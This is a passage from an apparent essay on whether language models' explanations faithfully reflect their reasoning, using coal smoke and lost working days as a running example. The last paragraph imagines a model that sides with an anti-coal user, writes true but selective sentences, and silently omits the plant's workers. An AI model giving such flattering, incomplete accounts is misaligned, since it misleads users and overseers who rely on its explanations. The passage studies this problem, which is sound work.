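Even a success would prove less than it seems to, because a model can look up a fact like Texas, but a mechanism has consequences well beyond a single question. Someone who understands how coal smoke keeps people at home will also expect filters to help, wind to spread the harm to other districts, and absences to rise in schools as well as factories. The strongest evidence would be a single internal change that shifts all of these predictions in the right direction. If the model had memorised a separate link for each question, the change would shift only one of them.

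This internal evidence is about what the model's judgement depends on, not whether the mechanism is true. A model could consistently rely on a false belief about how smoke affects health, so checking the mechanism still requires consulting doctors and data.

### Are unfaithful explanations worthless?

It seems that a causal explanation can be useful even if it played no part in the model's judgement. The claim that polluted air makes people ill is true or false regardless of why a model wrote it, and a reader can look it up. Similarly, an experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and give the textbook reasons afterwards. If those reasons are sound, the patient's family can check them and a student can learn from them. An explanation that helps a programmer repair a bug is also useful, even if the model found the bug some other way.

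Checking the steps can support a conclusion even when the model's judgement is doubtful. If every link from coal to lost working days holds, and the chain holds as a whole, the conclusion has support however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the steps or wants to know how the same model will judge the next case. For example, a correct explanation about smoke is little help in finding out whether a model gives in to its users' opinions.

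Steps that the model leaves out are a harder problem, and even a careful reader may miss them. Suppose a user asks whether a coal plant causes its region to lose more working days than it provides, and the prompt reveals that they campaign against coal. A model influenced by this could write three true sentences about smoke, illness and absence from work, answer "yes", and never mention the people who work at the plant. A reader who checked each sentence would find no mistake.
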